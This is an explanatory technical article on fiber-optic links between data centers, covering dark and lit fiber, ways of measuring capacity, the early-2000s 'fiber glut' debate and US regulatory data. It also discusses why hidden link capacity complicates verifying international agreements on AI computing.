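# Dark fiber, spare ducts and capacity upgrades that cannot be seen from outside

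## How a fiber link between two sites is built

A fiber-optic link carries data between two places as light in a thread of glass. Data centers, which house thousands of servers, depend on such links for nearly all the data they exchange with the outside, and their owners now also use them to make several buildings work on a single computing job. Long after the cable is buried, the owner can increase the link's capacity by switching on unused strands, pulling new cable through empty pipes, or installing faster equipment at the two ends. The ground above looks much the same after these changes, so it is hard to tell from outside how closely two data centers work together. This has lately become a concern for people who design international agreements on artificial intelligence.

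### From the trench inward

The outermost layer is the route, the path that pipes and cables follow between two places, whoever owns them. Routes tend to follow other construction. Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros (2024) note in *Multi-Datacenter Training*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, that most major roads, railways and power lines have fiber alongside, because a builder with a trenching crew already on site can add it at little extra cost.

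Buried pipes called ducts, or conduits, run along the route. Crews pull or blow cable through them, and the ducts themselves transmit nothing. The European Union's *Gigabit Infrastructure Act* (2024) gives network operators a right to ask for space in one another's ducts and manholes and on one another's poles. It classes ducts as "physical infrastructure" because they host a network without becoming an active part of it, and it excludes cables from that category, even unused ones.

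A cable is a sheath around many strands, each a single optical fiber. On new long-distance routes in the United States, one cable often holds 864 or 1,728 strands, according to *The Underappreciated Need to Enable AI and Data Center Growth* (2025), a paper from the Fiber Broadband Association, an American trade group. The industry measures length either in route miles, which count distance along the ground, or in fiber miles, which count every strand separately, and the two are easy to confuse. The association puts the US long-haul network at about 95,000 route miles and 159 million fiber miles, an average of nearly 1,700 strands side by side, spread over several owners' cables. Microsoft announced in *Infinite scale* (2025) that it had added over 120,000 fiber miles in a year for its AI network. Those fibers may span the continent, but 120,000 fiber miles would also fit in less than 140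 miles of a single 864-strand cable.

Each strand can carry many data streams at once, each on its own wavelength, or channel, which is a single color of infrared laser light. The wavelengths share the strand without mixing, much as radio stations share the air. Dukic, Khanna and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond the mega-data center*, a study by Microsoft and ETH Zurich of networks between neighboring data centers, assume 40 to 64 wavelengths per strand, each carrying 400 gigabits per second. In one of their examples, a data center needs 160 terabits per second of capacity to the outside, which 10 pairs of strands provide (10 pairs × 40 wavelengths × 400 gigabits per second).

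### The path of one bit

Data going from a server in one data center to a server in another first crosses the building through switches, which sort traffic between machines, and then reaches a transponder. The transponder turns the data into a modulated wavelength, and a second transponder at the other end of the link turns it back into data. Patel and colleagues describe a transponder as having a client side, with ports for the building's own equipment, and a line side, which faces the outside network. One unit might take in four streams of 200 gigabits per second and send out a single wavelength carrying 800 gigabits per second.

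Inside the transponder, a signal processor adds check bits so that the far end can repair errors, then varies the strength and phase of a laser beam to match the data. A common format uses both polarizations of the light, with sixteen possible states in each, so each symbol (one momentary state of the beam) carries eight bits.

Before the bit leaves the site, a multiplexer combines the wavelength carrying it with those from other transponders onto one strand. An amplifier usually strengthens the combined light, which then passes through the cable entry and into the duct. At the other end, a second amplifier strengthens the faint arriving light, and a demultiplexer separates the wavelengths. The transponder for the bit's wavelength recovers the bit and sends it to a switch, which delivers it to the server. Light travels through glass at about 208,000 kilometers per second, so it crosses 80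 kilometers of fiber in about 0.4 milliseconds.

Short links need much less of this equipment. For distances under about 50 kilometers, Patel and colleagues write, operators can plug small modules directly into the ports of their network switches. They can then combine the signals from up to 64 modules onto one pair of strands with an unpowered multiplexer, or give each module its own pair. These modules, usually called transceivers, are miniature transponders. Juniper, a maker of network equipment, lists one that draws at most 20 watts.

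The strands are used in pairs, called fiber pairs, with one strand carrying data in each direction. The reference diagram in 400ZR, a standard for 400-gigabit links between data centers from the industry body OIF, shows separate transmitting and receiving points at each end. A single strand can carry light both ways, as it does in many home broadband networks. This is harder on a high-capacity link because some of the outgoing light, which is far stronger than the incoming light, scatters back, and the usual amplifiers work in only one direction. When the cable has hundreds of strands, using a second one is cheaper than working around these problems.

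### Why long routes need amplifiers

Glass absorbs and scatters a little of the light that passes through it. Dukic and colleagues use a typical loss of 0.25 decibels per kilometer. Every 10 decibels of loss cuts the light to a tenth of its strength, so a tenth remains after 40 kilometers and a hundredth after 80. According to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?*, Microsoft has joined AI data centers in Wisconsin and Atlanta that are roughly 700 miles apart. At the same rate of loss, a one-milliwatt laser in Wisconsin would deliver about one photon to Atlanta every sixty thousand years without amplification along the way.

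On long routes, operators place in-line amplifiers in huts beside the route to restore the strength of the light without first converting the signal to electricity. Each amplifier boosts all the wavelengths on its strand together. A typical amplifier has a gain of 20 decibels, which offsets the loss over 80 kilometers (50 miles) of fiber at 0.25 decibels per kilometer. The Fiber Broadband Association says amplifier sites are about 50 miles apart, while Patel and colleagues give a range of 60 to 100 kilometers. These sites need electric power, a building and road access, and often take up more than an acre. A 700-mile route would have at least thirteen of them.

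Each amplifier also adds noise, which limits how many a link can use. Dukic and colleagues measured this in a laboratory by chaining amplifiers together, with artificial losses between them to imitate the fiber. The first amplifier lowered the signal-to-noise ratio by about 4.5 decibels, and each doubling of the number of amplifiers after that lowered it by about 3 more. The 400ZR modules could tolerate a reduction of 11 decibels, of which the researchers set aside about 2 for other imperfections. That left room for three amplifiers, one at each end and one in a hut between them, for a total reach of 120 kilometers. Transponders built for long distances cost several times as much and reach thousands of kilometers. Beyond that range, a station along the route has to convert the light to an electronic signal, clean it up and resend it from another set of transponders.

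Short links need almost none of this. Two data centers up to 80 kilometers apart need only fiber between them if each has an amplifier in its building. Shorter links can work without amplifiers. OIF allows 11 decibels of loss on an unamplified 400ZR link with one wavelength, which would be 44 kilometers of fiber at 0.25 decibels per kilometer. Connectors and splices add loss too, so Juniper's data sheet lists a shorter reach, under 40 kilometers.

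An outside observer can see the powered huts that stand at regular intervals along a long link, each with a door and an electricity meter. A link between two campuses on opposite sides of a city may have no powered equipment between its ends.

### Dark and lit

A strand is dark when no transmission equipment is working on it, and lit when equipment is sending signals through it. The US Code of Federal Regulations' *Specific unbundling requirements* (2013), which covers the parts of their networks that established telephone companies must open to competitors, similarly defines dark fiber as fiber in an existing cable "that has not yet been activated through optronics". Optronics are the lasers, receivers and related electronics. The words "not yet" fit new cable better than old, because a strand that carried traffic for ten years is physically dark again once its owner removes the equipment,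 and the owner can light it again.

The industry also uses "dark fiber" for a kind of contract. The Fiber Broadband Association explains it as fiber that data center operators "lease and light themselves". The owner supplies only the fiber and the tenant supplies the transponders that light it, so a company's "dark fiber" may well be running at full load. An inspector who finds the term in a contract can tell who owns the transponders but not whether they are on.

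A lit fiber is evidence of a working link, but poor evidence of how much data the two ends are exchanging. Patel and colleagues report that many operators begin with only a few wavelengths on a strand and add others as demand grows. A wavelength can also be on without carrying any data. Under the 400ZR standard, a module whose link is up may send a continuous stream of idle characters when its switch has nothing ready for it.

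### Why anyone would check

Suppose that an agreement limits how much AI computing a single site may hold, or lets inspectors skip sites below a certain size. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) describe how a government could evade it by splitting the computing among small sites. Twenty data centers with 5,000 Nvidia H100 AI chips each hold as many chips as one data center with 100,000. If the twenty can train a model together, a limit on each site does not limit the total computing used to train it. Scher and Thiergart expect the split to reduce efficiency, but point out that a government determined to cheat could easily afford even a 30 percent increase in cost. Each small site would draw about 6 megawatts, which they think is too little to reveal it. In *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, Microsoft already presents its data centers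 in those two places as parts of one network that supports a single training job. The company built some of the fiber for that network new and repurposed some that it had acquired years before.

An inspector would therefore want to know which sites are linked and how much data those links can carry. Finding the links is harder than following a cable, because switching equipment along the way can pass a wavelength from one cable to the next without converting it to an electronic signal, so two sites can have a direct optical connection although no single cable runs between them. Capacity matters because chips that train one model must keep exchanging results, and a link that is ample for email and backups may be far too slow for that, though the speed needed depends heavily on the training method. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than buildings, partly because they think a state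 could hide a cluster of 5,000 chips. But they also see promise in a bandwidth rule under which a group of, say, 128 chips could have fast connections among themselves and only a slow one to everything else, fast enough to deliver a model's answers but too slow for the group to take part in training. The usefulness of such a rule depends on how well someone can check the slow connection.

An outsider who traces a link's route, and perhaps opens a manhole and counts the cables, cannot determine its capacity from those observations alone, because capacity depends mostly on equipment inside the data centers. A 60-kilometer route with one cable in one duct might have a single lit pair carrying one 400-gigabit wavelength, or ten lit pairs carrying 40 such wavelengths each, which is four hundred times the capacity. The trench, duct and cable would be identical in both cases. All the additional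 equipment would be inside the two data centers, and it would account for most of the cost. At the rough prices that Dukic and colleagues gave in 2020, a pair of strands rented for about $3,600 a year, while the 80 modules needed to fill it with 40 wavelengths cost about $104,000 a year.

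## Potential, equipped, lit and used capacity

Two people can honestly give capacity figures for the same cable that differ by a factor of thousands, usually because they are measuring different things. An agreement that limited the links between data centers would have to specify which kind of capacity it limited.

Potential capacity is what a route could carry if its owner equipped every strand with current technology. MainOne's *Submarine Cable 101* (2024), a primer from a West African cable operator, defines it much the same way for undersea cables, where the owner would only have to equip the ends. On land, the owner of a long route would also have to add amplifiers in the huts.

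Equipped capacity is the total data rate that the strands with amplifiers and terminal systems already installed could carry if every channel were in use. A terminal system contains the multiplexer and demultiplexer, with a slot for each channel. According to an article in Laser Focus World, an operator buys this system and the amplifiers first and can then add transmitter cards one at a time. Lit capacity is the total data rate of the channels that are switched on.

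Traffic is the data actually sent. It changes from minute to minute, so a traffic figure is hard to interpret without knowing whether it is an average or a peak.

Potential, equipped and lit capacity are all products of the same three factors:

capacity = fiber pairs × channels per pair × data rate per channel

Capacity is given for each direction. Potential capacity is what the route could carry if every fiber pair used the most channels and the highest rate that current equipment allows. Lit capacity is what the channels that are on carry at their current rates when fully used. Traffic is lit capacity multiplied by the fraction in use.

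### One cable, two answers

Around 2000, carriers were laying cables with up to 432 strands, or 216 pairs. Suppose the owner of such a cable has lit one pair, with 80 channels at 10 gigabits per second each. The lit capacity is 1 × 80 × 10 = 800 gigabits per second, or 0.8 terabits per second. If the owner switched on only 8 of the 80 channels, the equipped capacity would still be 0.8 terabits per second, but the lit capacity would be 0.08 terabits per second.

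Suppose each of the 216 pairs runs at 57.6 terabits per second, a rate that recent terminal equipment can reach on a single pair. The cable would then carry 216 × 57.6 = 12,442 terabits per second, or about 12.4 petabits per second, more than 15,000 times as much. Lighting the dark pairs accounts for a factor of 216, and faster equipment for a factor of 72.

The larger figure holds only if the old fiber can carry the new signals. Some cannot, at least in the usual band of wavelengths. The Japanese carrier NTT had installed a type of fiber in which wavelengths in that band interfere with one another, and Laser Focus World reported that NTT was nearly the only buyer of systems for a different band, which avoided the problem. Predictions about old fiber can also be too pessimistic. In 2002, a manager at the fiber maker OFS thought that any fiber needing correction for distortion at 10 gigabits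 per second would probably be useless at 40, but transponders that correct much of this distortion electronically arrived some years later.

The calculation also assumes that the route is short enough for each pair to carry 57.6 terabits per second. Claude Shannon's formula for the maximum data rate of a noisy channel implies that each doubling of the number of amplifiers reduces capacity by about one bit per symbol in each polarization, as long as the signal is well above the noise. A channel already at its limit with four bits per symbol in each polarization would drop to two after two doublings, halving its data rate. A long route would also need amplifiers for all 216 pairs in every hut. The figure of 12.4 petabits per second is therefore most believable for a cable of good fiber between neighboring towns.

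### The American "fiber glut"

In the late 1990s, US carriers built long-distance networks believing that Internet traffic was doubling every three months. It was doubling about once a year, and by 2001 investors wanted to know how much of the new capacity was idle.

The investment bank Merrill Lynch published the most quoted estimate in March 2001, and two of its analysts explained it in Lightwave's *Up and down with the analysts* (2001). TeleChoice, a consulting firm, replied later that year with a study of routes between large cities, which eWeek covered on its release. The research firm TeleGeography then gave Laser Focus World its estimates of lit and potential capacity. Another figure, that carriers had lit only 5 percent of their fiber, had no clear origin. Hardy's *Is too much fiber not enough?* (2002) lists it among the claims that OFS was trying to rebut.

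| Figure | What it counts | As a share of |
|---|---|---|
| 3% (Merrill Lynch) | Average traffic | Capacity in service |
| 35% (Merrill Lynch) | Lit strands | All strands |
| 5% (origin unclear) | Lit strands | All strands |
| 63% (TeleChoice) | Routes where peak demand reached 70% of lit capacity | 22 routes between 12 large cities |
| 1.3% (TeleGeography) | Lit capacity | Potential capacity into Chicago |

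Only the 5 and 35 percent figures measure the same thing, the share of fiber that was lit, and they contradict each other. Hardy's explanation is that people had confused the measures. Someone who remembered that 3 percent of capacity was in use would find 5 percent a reasonable guess for lit fiber, although Merrill Lynch's own estimate was 35 percent. OFS put the historical range for lit fiber at 30 to 60 percent. A figure near 5 percent could be right for a newly built network, but not for the country. TeleGeography's estimate that 10 percent of fibers carried traffic is harder to reconcile with 35 percent. It came more than a year later and may describe mainly long-distance networks, where the newest cables were nearly empty.

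Merrill Lynch's researchers reached the 3 percent figure by estimating how many lines were active, what kind of traffic they carried, how long connections lasted and how much bandwidth each one needed, then comparing the total with the capacity available. Hardy describes this as "active capacity", which would exclude dark fiber, but TeleChoice's executives complained that estimates of this kind lumped lit and dark fiber together. If the 3 percent had covered all fiber, and 35 percent of the fiber was lit, average use of the lit part would have been nearly 9 percent.

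Even on Hardy's reading, 3 percent does not mean that carriers could have filled the other 97 percent. Simon Leopold, one of the Merrill Lynch analysts, estimated that about 40 percent of a typical network's capacity was protection bandwidth, reserved for when a link fails. Three percent of the total capacity is 5 percent of the remaining 60 percent. Carriers also build for peak traffic. Leopold had heard that voice traffic peaked at three times its average and that data could spike to twenty times. A link with average use of 5 percent would be full during a twentyfold spike. Few links carry traffic that spiky, but the example shows that average use is a poor guide to whether a link is full.

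Low use also has causes other than overbuilding. According to Laser Focus World, about 40 companies ran Internet backbones in the United States, many of them on the same intercity routes. Standard data rates quadrupled at each step, from 622 megabits per second to 2.5 gigabits and then 10, so a carrier that had slightly outgrown one rate had to buy four times the capacity.

TeleChoice compared lit capacity with peak demand on each of 22 routes. It collected data from 25 carriers and modeled demand from 28 uses of the network, including email, web browsing and film distribution. On 14 of the routes, demand was at least 70 percent of lit capacity, the level at which carriers traditionally light more. "At or near capacity" referred to this threshold, so a route could meet it with nine-tenths of its strands still dark.

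The 3 and 63 percent figures are therefore compatible. Merrill Lynch later put the ratio of peak to average traffic at 5 or 6. Multiplying 3 percent by 5.5 and leaving out protection bandwidth gives about 27 percent at the peak nationwide. A route two and a half times as busy as the average would reach TeleChoice's threshold, and a study of the main routes between the largest cities could easily have found several. The 63 percent figure could still be wrong. TeleChoice's demand figures came from a model, and Williams Communications, a carrier with an obvious interest in the answer, paid part of the study's cost, as Compound Semiconductor's *Debate rages over fiber glut* noted at the time.

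TeleGeography's Chicago figure is the share of potential capacity that was lit, and does not measure traffic. The firm estimated that the cables into the city could carry 1,800 terabits per second, and that carriers had lit 1.3 percent of this, or about 23 terabits per second. It also estimated that carriers used 10 percent of their fibers and had lit 10 percent of the channels on those. Multiplying these shares, as in the capacity formula, gives 1 percent, close to the Chicago result.

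Carriers had lit a much higher share of the potential capacity of undersea cables. Across the Atlantic they had lit 2.7 of a possible 12.3 terabits per second, or 22 percent, and across the Pacific 19 percent. An undersea cable can power only a limited number of amplifiers, which lowers its potential capacity, so the higher shares do not necessarily mean that carriers had planned better.

Potential capacity also rises whenever a better transponder comes on the market. At 0.8 terabits per second per pair, a potential capacity of 1,800 terabits per second would need 2,250 fiber pairs, or about ten cables of 432 strands. If the same pairs could run at 57.6 terabits per second each, their potential capacity would be about 130 petabits per second. The lit share would then fall from 1.3 percent to 0.02 percent, even though the fiber and the 23 terabits per second lit at the time would be unchanged.

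### Whether dark fiber counts as supply

The confusion over measures reflected a disagreement about whether dark fiber counted as supply at all. The fiber makers Corning and OFS said it did not, and that lit capacity was much closer to demand. An analyst quoted in Light Reading's *Solution for the Fiber Glut* put the cost of lighting a fiber at 10 to 20 times the cost of the fiber, so turning potential capacity into lit capacity took a great deal of money, which carriers did not have in 2002. But lighting a fiber required no trench or permit, and a carrier could do it in stages. Dark fiber is therefore supply for someone estimating how much data two sites could exchange a year from now, though not for a customer who needs bandwidth next week.

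The fiber makers' side then predicted a shortage. By April 2002 Merrill Lynch had raised its estimate of average use to 10.7 percent, partly because the new figure accounted for protection bandwidth. OFS multiplied this by a peak-to-average ratio of 10 and concluded that peak demand would need 107 percent of existing capacity. The president of the Telecommunications Industry Association warned that some people would pick up the phone and hear no dial tone. With Merrill Lynch's ratio of 5 or 6, the same calculation gives a peak of 54 to 64 percent, which is below the level at which carriers add capacity.

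The shortage did not come. Shing Yin, an analyst at the research firm RHK, estimated that Internet traffic at the end of 2002 was 5 to 15 percent of what "fully provisioned" backbones could carry. "Fully provisioned" here seems to refer to equipped capacity. *Dark Fiber Is Lighting Up*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that more than 60 telecom companies had gone bankrupt by then and that carriers laid comparatively little new fiber for most of the decade.

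In *What caused the telecom crash*, Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician who had worked at AT&T, estimates that between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001 the miles of long-distance fiber grew fivefold and better equipment raised the amount each fiber could carry a hundredfold. Potential capacity therefore grew about 500 times, while demand grew about 4 times.

The estimate for demand follows from Odlyzko's earlier figures. At the end of 1997, the Internet used 10 percent of the bandwidth on US long-distance networks and was doubling every year. Private data lines used 45 percent and were growing by 40 percent a year, and voice used the other 45 percent and was growing by 10 percent a year. At those rates, the total grows almost exactly fourfold in four years. In Odlyzko's view, investors believed an impossible growth rate for the Internet and then wrongly applied it to the whole network.

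The factors of 5 and 100 also show that there would have been a surplus even if carriers had laid no new cable in those four years, because potential capacity would still have grown 25 times faster than demand.

### What regulators counted

For years, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US telecommunications, asked carriers how much of their fiber was lit. Jonathan Kraushaar of the FCC ran the survey, mostly by telephone, and carriers answered voluntarily. His *Fiber Deployment Update* for 1996 lists lit shares for six long-distance carriers, including Sprint at 80 percent of its fiber miles, AT&T at 53 percent, and Qwest, which had only just begun to build, at 5.5 percent. Local telephone companies ranged from 14.5 percent at Ameritech to 52 percent at GTE.

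The long-distance carriers that answered had lit about 59 percent of their fiber miles, and the local companies about 32 percent. Together, the two groups had lit 36 percent, close to Merrill Lynch's figure of 35 percent a few years later. Merrill Lynch drew on FCC data, so the two figures may not be independent.

The survey counted a strand as lit if it had working equipment along its whole length and could provide even one voice circuit, which takes 64 kilobits per second. A strand running at 10 gigabits per second, over 150,000 times as much, counted the same. Kraushaar warned that the lit share did not indicate how many circuits were operating, and that spare routes kept ready for failures raised that share.

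But the survey also covered circuits in use, measured in DS-3s, a telephone industry unit of about 45 megabits per second. AT&T's answers for 1996 work out to an average of about 20 DS-3s per lit pair, or just under 1 gigabit per second. The newest systems carriers were installing that year could carry 192 per pair. If its fiber and amplifier sites had suited the new equipment, AT&T could have multiplied its capacity by about nine without lighting another strand.

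Sprint's figures show a carrier lighting fiber that was already in the ground. *Fiber Deployment Update* (Kraushaar 1996), the previous edition of the survey, lists Sprint's network at 22,996 route miles and 467,200 fiber miles at the end of both 1994 and 1995. The lit share rose from 55.8 to 77.2 percent during 1995. If the figures are right, Sprint lit about 100,000 fiber miles without adding any cable. Kraushaar cautioned that sudden jumps like this can come from a change in reporting, and noted that Sprint seemed to have changed how it produced its data. Still, Sprint had announced in March 1994 that new equipment would let it more than double the capacity of its existing system.

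A company's reported lit share can depend on which strands it counts. AT&T's lit share for 1995 was 47.3 percent in one edition and 54.7 percent in the next. The share rose because AT&T had removed test fiber and some other strands from its total, while the amount of lit fiber it reported fell only slightly.

The FCC's list of these surveys, in *Telephone Industry Infrastructure and Service Quality*, ends with the edition for 1998, published in September 1999. People arguing about the glut two years later had no current official count. The FCC kept collecting some data from the largest local companies. Its *Infrastructure*, which runs to 2007, gives the length of their fiber cables and the number of channels equipped and working, but not the share of strands lit. In 2008 the FCC released carriers from much of this reporting too, as it explained in a note on the missing data.

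No comparable official count of fiber on land seems to exist in the United States today. The closest count covers undersea cables between the country and others. According to the FCC's *2022 Circuit Capacity Data For U.S.-International Submarine Cables*, these cables had 5,274 terabits per second of available capacity at the end of 2022. Companies with rights to capacity on them had activated 16.7 percent of what they held. The share was 45 percent on Pacific routes and 5 percent on routes within the Americas.

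"Available" here includes unlit capacity, as the FCC clarified in December 2018. That clarification may have affected the figures for Taino-Carib, a small Caribbean cable whose operator reported 120 gigabits per second for 2017 and 40,400 for 2018. New terminal equipment could explain part of the increase, but the more likely cause of a jump of more than 300 times is a switch from reporting lit capacity to reporting potential capacity.

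The FCC is changing how it collects data on undersea cable capacity. In August 2025 it was still citing totals from the 2022 data, according to RCR Wireless' *FCC aims to boost subsea cable development* (2025). It has since dropped the separate report that cable operators filed. Companies that hold capacity will eventually have to report available, planned and design capacity themselves, and say whether they control the terminal equipment at the American and foreign ends of each cable. These new requirements had not taken effect as of February 2026, according to the FCC's *Office of International Affairs Reminds Cable Landing Licensees and Common Carriers* (2026).

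### Why carriers keep the figures to themselves

Operators of only 7 of the 64 undersea cables let the FCC publish their capacity for 2022. The rest asked for confidential treatment, so their figures appear only in regional totals. On land, carriers have mostly treated such numbers as trade secrets since the breakup of the telephone monopolies. Laser Focus World blamed this secrecy for letting the myth that internet traffic doubled every three months survive so long.

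Part of the reason is price. Light Reading reported that the yearly lease on a 155-megabit line between Los Angeles and New York fell from $1.8 million in early 2000 to $200,000 two years later. A customer who knows that a seller has hundreds of idle strands on a route can bargain harder, and a competitor with the same information can tell where the seller could add capacity quickly.

Carriers also had investors to worry about. An OFS executive told Hardy and other journalists in 2002 that carriers seemed to be managing their spending to suit Wall Street rather than their networks. A carrier that admitted it was running short of capacity would have to explain why it was buying equipment during a supposed glut.

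Some carriers did not want people to know they sold dark fiber. The research firm Atlantic-ACM used to ask customers to rate dark fiber providers in its surveys, but stopped because most providers disliked being on the list. They preferred to sell lit services, which bring in more money as a customer's traffic grows, and they worried that a company leasing their dark fiber might turn out to be a competitor.

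Carriers do not always have an exact figure to withhold. Some of those that answered Kraushaar's survey had multiplied the length of their routes by an assumed number of fibers instead of counting their lit strands.

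## Dark strands in cables already laid

A carrier that has filled every channel on its lit pairs can light another pair if its cable has an unused one. Most cables are laid with far more strands than their owners need, because fiber is a small part of the cost of a new route.

Before laying cable, a builder has to find a continuous strip of land, obtain permits and dig. Troy Lupe, chief networks officer of the American fiber company Zayo, says building a long-haul route takes "years of planning, permitting and materials", according to Telecompaper's *Zayo extends long-term fibre-optic cable supply contract with Corning*. Most of this work costs about the same whether the cable has a hundred strands or a thousand. A builder who installs too few may have to send crews back along the whole route, so builders tend to install more than they expect to need. Some also lay extra strands to sell.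 Qwest, a large carrier of the late 1990s, planned to recover part of its costs by building for other companies at the same time.

Two remarks from the glut years suggest that the fiber itself added little to the cost of a route. Qwest's *Form 8-K* (2001), a filing with the US securities regulator, summarizes a call in which chief executive Joseph Nacchio said that every dollar spent on laying fiber required another $1 or $2 to light it. The analyst quoted in Light Reading put the cost of lighting a fiber at 10 to 20 times the cost of the fiber itself. If both were right, the fiber made up about a tenth of the cost of laying it, and doubling the number of strands would have made a route only about 10 percent more expensive to lay. The two speakers may not have been counting the same things, so this is a rough estimate at best.

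### From 432 strands to 13,824

Around 2000, carriers were laying 432-strand cables. The largest size on sale has since doubled five times, to 864, 1,728, 3,456, 6,912 and 13,824 strands. The Japanese maker Fujikura announced its 6,912-strand cable in November 2018, according to Converge Digest's *Fujikura releases 6,912 fiber count optical cable* (2018). Wirenet's *Lightera high fiber count cable reaches 13,824 fibers for data centers* reports that two manufacturers have since doubled that strand count.

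Cable makers fit more strands into a cable by thinning the plastic coating on each one, which reduces the strand's diameter from 250 micrometers to 200 or less. They have also replaced stiff ribbons of 12 strands with flexible ones that roll up and fill the gaps. Most cable in the ground is older and has fewer strands. The Fiber Broadband Association estimates that the occupied ducts on American long-haul routes hold an average of 400 strands each.

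Cables pack strands at different densities, so a cable's thickness is a poor guide to how many strands it has. BSAI's data sheet *DUCT Cable GYFS-6 G652D* describes a cable with 6 strands that is 10.8 millimeters across. Lightera, a brand of Japan's Furukawa Electric, sells one that has 144 times as many strands, 864, and is only 0.6 millimeters thicker, at 11.4 millimeters. Steel armor, filling and plastic take up most of the space in the 6-strand cable.

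| Strands | Outer diameter |
|---|---|
| 6 | 10.8 mm |
| 864 | 11.4 or 13.5 mm, depending on the maker |
| 1,728 | 25 mm |
| 3,456 | 32 mm |
| 6,912 | 29 or 39 mm, depending on the maker |
| 13,824 | under 40 mm |

Corning makes the larger 864-strand cable and the 1,728- and 3,456-strand samples described by FOA, an association for fiber technicians. Both samples use the older stiff ribbons, which is why the 3,456-strand cable is thicker than Lightera's 6,912-strand cable. Prysmian's *FlexRibbon™ whitepaper* describes the 39-millimeter version.

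A cable's thickness sets an upper limit on its strand count. An 11-millimeter cable can't hold 6,912 strands that are each 200 micrometers wide, for example, because they would need more than twice its cross-section. Makers usually print the strand count on the sheath, so someone who gets into a manhole may be able to read it. Neither the thickness nor the printed count shows how many of the strands are lit.

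### Lighting a dark pair

The first step is to obtain the right to use the strands. A carrier that owns the cable can assign a pair to the job. Anyone else has to lease one or buy an indefeasible right of use, a long-term right to particular strands that is close to ownership. Qwest sold many of these, and the Securities and Exchange Commission later sued it over how it had reported the revenue.

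Qwest's contract with Integra, a smaller carrier in Nebraska, had typical lease terms. Integra could lease dark fiber by the pair, and later by the single strand, and had to supply its own electronics. It could lease no more than a quarter of the available dark strands in each cable segment, or four strands if that was more.

Technicians then test the strands by sending pulses of light in at one end and timing the faint reflections that come back. This shows how much light the glass loses and where any breaks or bad joints are. An 80-kilometer strand should lose about 20 decibels. An old one that loses 0.30 decibels per kilometer would lose 24, so only about 40 percent as much light would arrive. The operator might need stronger amplifiers or have to accept a lower data rate.

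The next step is to make any missing connections along the route. Cable arrives on reels, and the longest piece of Corning's 864-strand cable is 6 kilometers, so an 80-kilometer route has at least 13 joints. Crews normally join all the strands when they lay the cable, often a whole ribbon at a time, using a machine that melts the ends together, so a dark strand is usually already continuous. The remaining gaps tend to be where a path passes from one cable to another, or where a strand ends in a manhole short of the building. A technician can splice these by hand in the field, or plug in a short patch cord if the gap is inside a building.

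On a long route, the pair also needs amplifiers. Data Center Frontier's *Zayo, NVIDIA Build the Long-Haul Backbone for Distributed AI* describes a 622-mile route that Zayo recently finished from Umatilla, Oregon, to Reno, Nevada, with 13 amplifier sites. The sites are about 44 miles apart. Since the usual amplifiers work in one direction, lighting one more pair would take two at each site, or 26 in all, and lighting a hundred more would take 2,600. The huts that house the amplifiers can serve many pairs if they have enough power and space. If nobody has ever lit a cable on the route, someone has to build the huts first. A short link between neighboring data centers doesn't need them.

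The operator then installs a multiplexer and transponders at each end, connects them to the strands and turns on the lasers. Engineers adjust the power of each wavelength and watch the error rate, often for a day or more, before the switches send real data. Other fiber pairs in the cable can keep working throughout.

### How long it takes and what it costs

Carriers seldom publish how long it takes to light a single pair. Zhao (赵), in *英伟达的「地下」战役*, an article for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, says it usually takes 18 to 36 months to bring dark fiber into commercial use, but cites no source. The article is about a nationwide US network and mentions installing equipment and building the last stretch of fiber to each data center, so the figure does not fit two sites where cable already runs into both buildings. On a short route of that kind, with tested strands and the modules already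 on site, the physical work could plausibly take a few days. Waiting for the equipment to arrive would probably take longer.

The cost of lighting a pair depends mostly on how many wavelengths the operator wants. At the 2020 prices from Dukic and colleagues, the first 400-gigabit wavelength on a short pair would have cost about $6,200 a year, including the strands and a module at each end, while all 40 would have cost about $107,600. These figures exclude the multiplexers and amplifiers, but they show that an operator can light a pair for relatively little and spend most of the money later.

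*U.S. Long Distance Fiber Optic Networks*, a NASA study from the 1980s, found that multiplexing equipment was the largest part of the cost of a long-distance circuit.

Nacchio's estimate of $1 or $2 to light the fiber for every dollar spent laying it is harder to apply to a single pair. It could refer to lighting every strand in the cable or only the first few, which would give very different costs per pair. Nacchio was also trying to calm investors who feared a glut, so a high cost of lighting suited his argument. Prices were changing too, and Qwest noted the "declining cost of network equipment" in another filing from the same week.

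Still, the reasoning behind the ratio was sound. Nacchio argued that money already spent on a trench was no reason to spend more on lighting the fiber in it, and that owners would light it only if the extra spending earned a satisfactory return. This helps explain why so much fiber stayed dark for years after 2001. His reasoning is less reassuring for an agreement on AI computing, because a government that wanted to connect two sites in secret would not need the link to make a profit.

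### Why a strand may be dark

A count of dark strands includes fiber in quite different conditions. Some has never carried a signal. The owner laid it for future growth or for sale, and lighting it takes only the steps above.

Operators keep other strands dark for repairs. If a lit strand develops a fault, technicians can move its signal to a spare one in the same cable. Operators also keep capacity on other routes in case an excavator cuts the whole cable. Repair strands are in good condition and often already have connectors on both ends, so they may be the quickest to light, but using them leaves the operator without a spare when something breaks.

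A strand can also be dark because a tenant has leased it but not yet installed equipment. Leasing early lets large buyers secure strands on a busy route years before they need them. A test of the glass would show such a strand as dark even though the owner's records would list it as sold.

Retired strands once carried traffic and went dark when the operator moved that traffic to faster equipment or a newer cable. They are known to have worked, although they may have aged since. Some still have old equipment attached. In the Nebraska contract, Qwest promised not to remove any regenerators already in the middle of a dark strand. Regenerators, which resend the signal electronically, usually work at one fixed data rate, so a new tenant who wanted modern speeds would probably have to bypass them.

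Some old fiber is unfit for certain uses because it loses too much light, has too many poor splices or distorts fast signals, as NTT's fiber did in the usual band of wavelengths. A strand that cannot carry 800 gigabits per second on each wavelength over 1,000 kilometers may still carry 100 gigabits per second across a city.

A carrier that reports no dark fiber on a route may mean that it has none left to sell. The cable may still contain repair strands, retired strands and strands that tenants have yet to light. An inspector would need to ask for the status of every strand in the cable, including those that belong to someone else.

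### Are the spare strands running out?

The best figures on how much American fiber was lit are more than twenty years old, and AI companies have been buying a lot of dark fiber. If they have used up most of the spare fiber, hidden capacity in old cables would be a smaller concern.

Zayo's sales are the main published evidence. Zayo reported in 2026 that demand for its long-haul dark fiber had doubled between 2024 and 2025, and that demand within some cities had risen by up to 20 times. Technology companies with very large data centers, together with other carriers, made 95 percent of the purchases of its long-haul fiber, according to ISE Magazine's *AI Infrastructure Expansion Drives Record Demand for Fiber Networks and Bandwidth Capacity*. The year before, Zayo had forecast that long-haul demand would grow by about 35 percent a year, well below the doubling it later reported.

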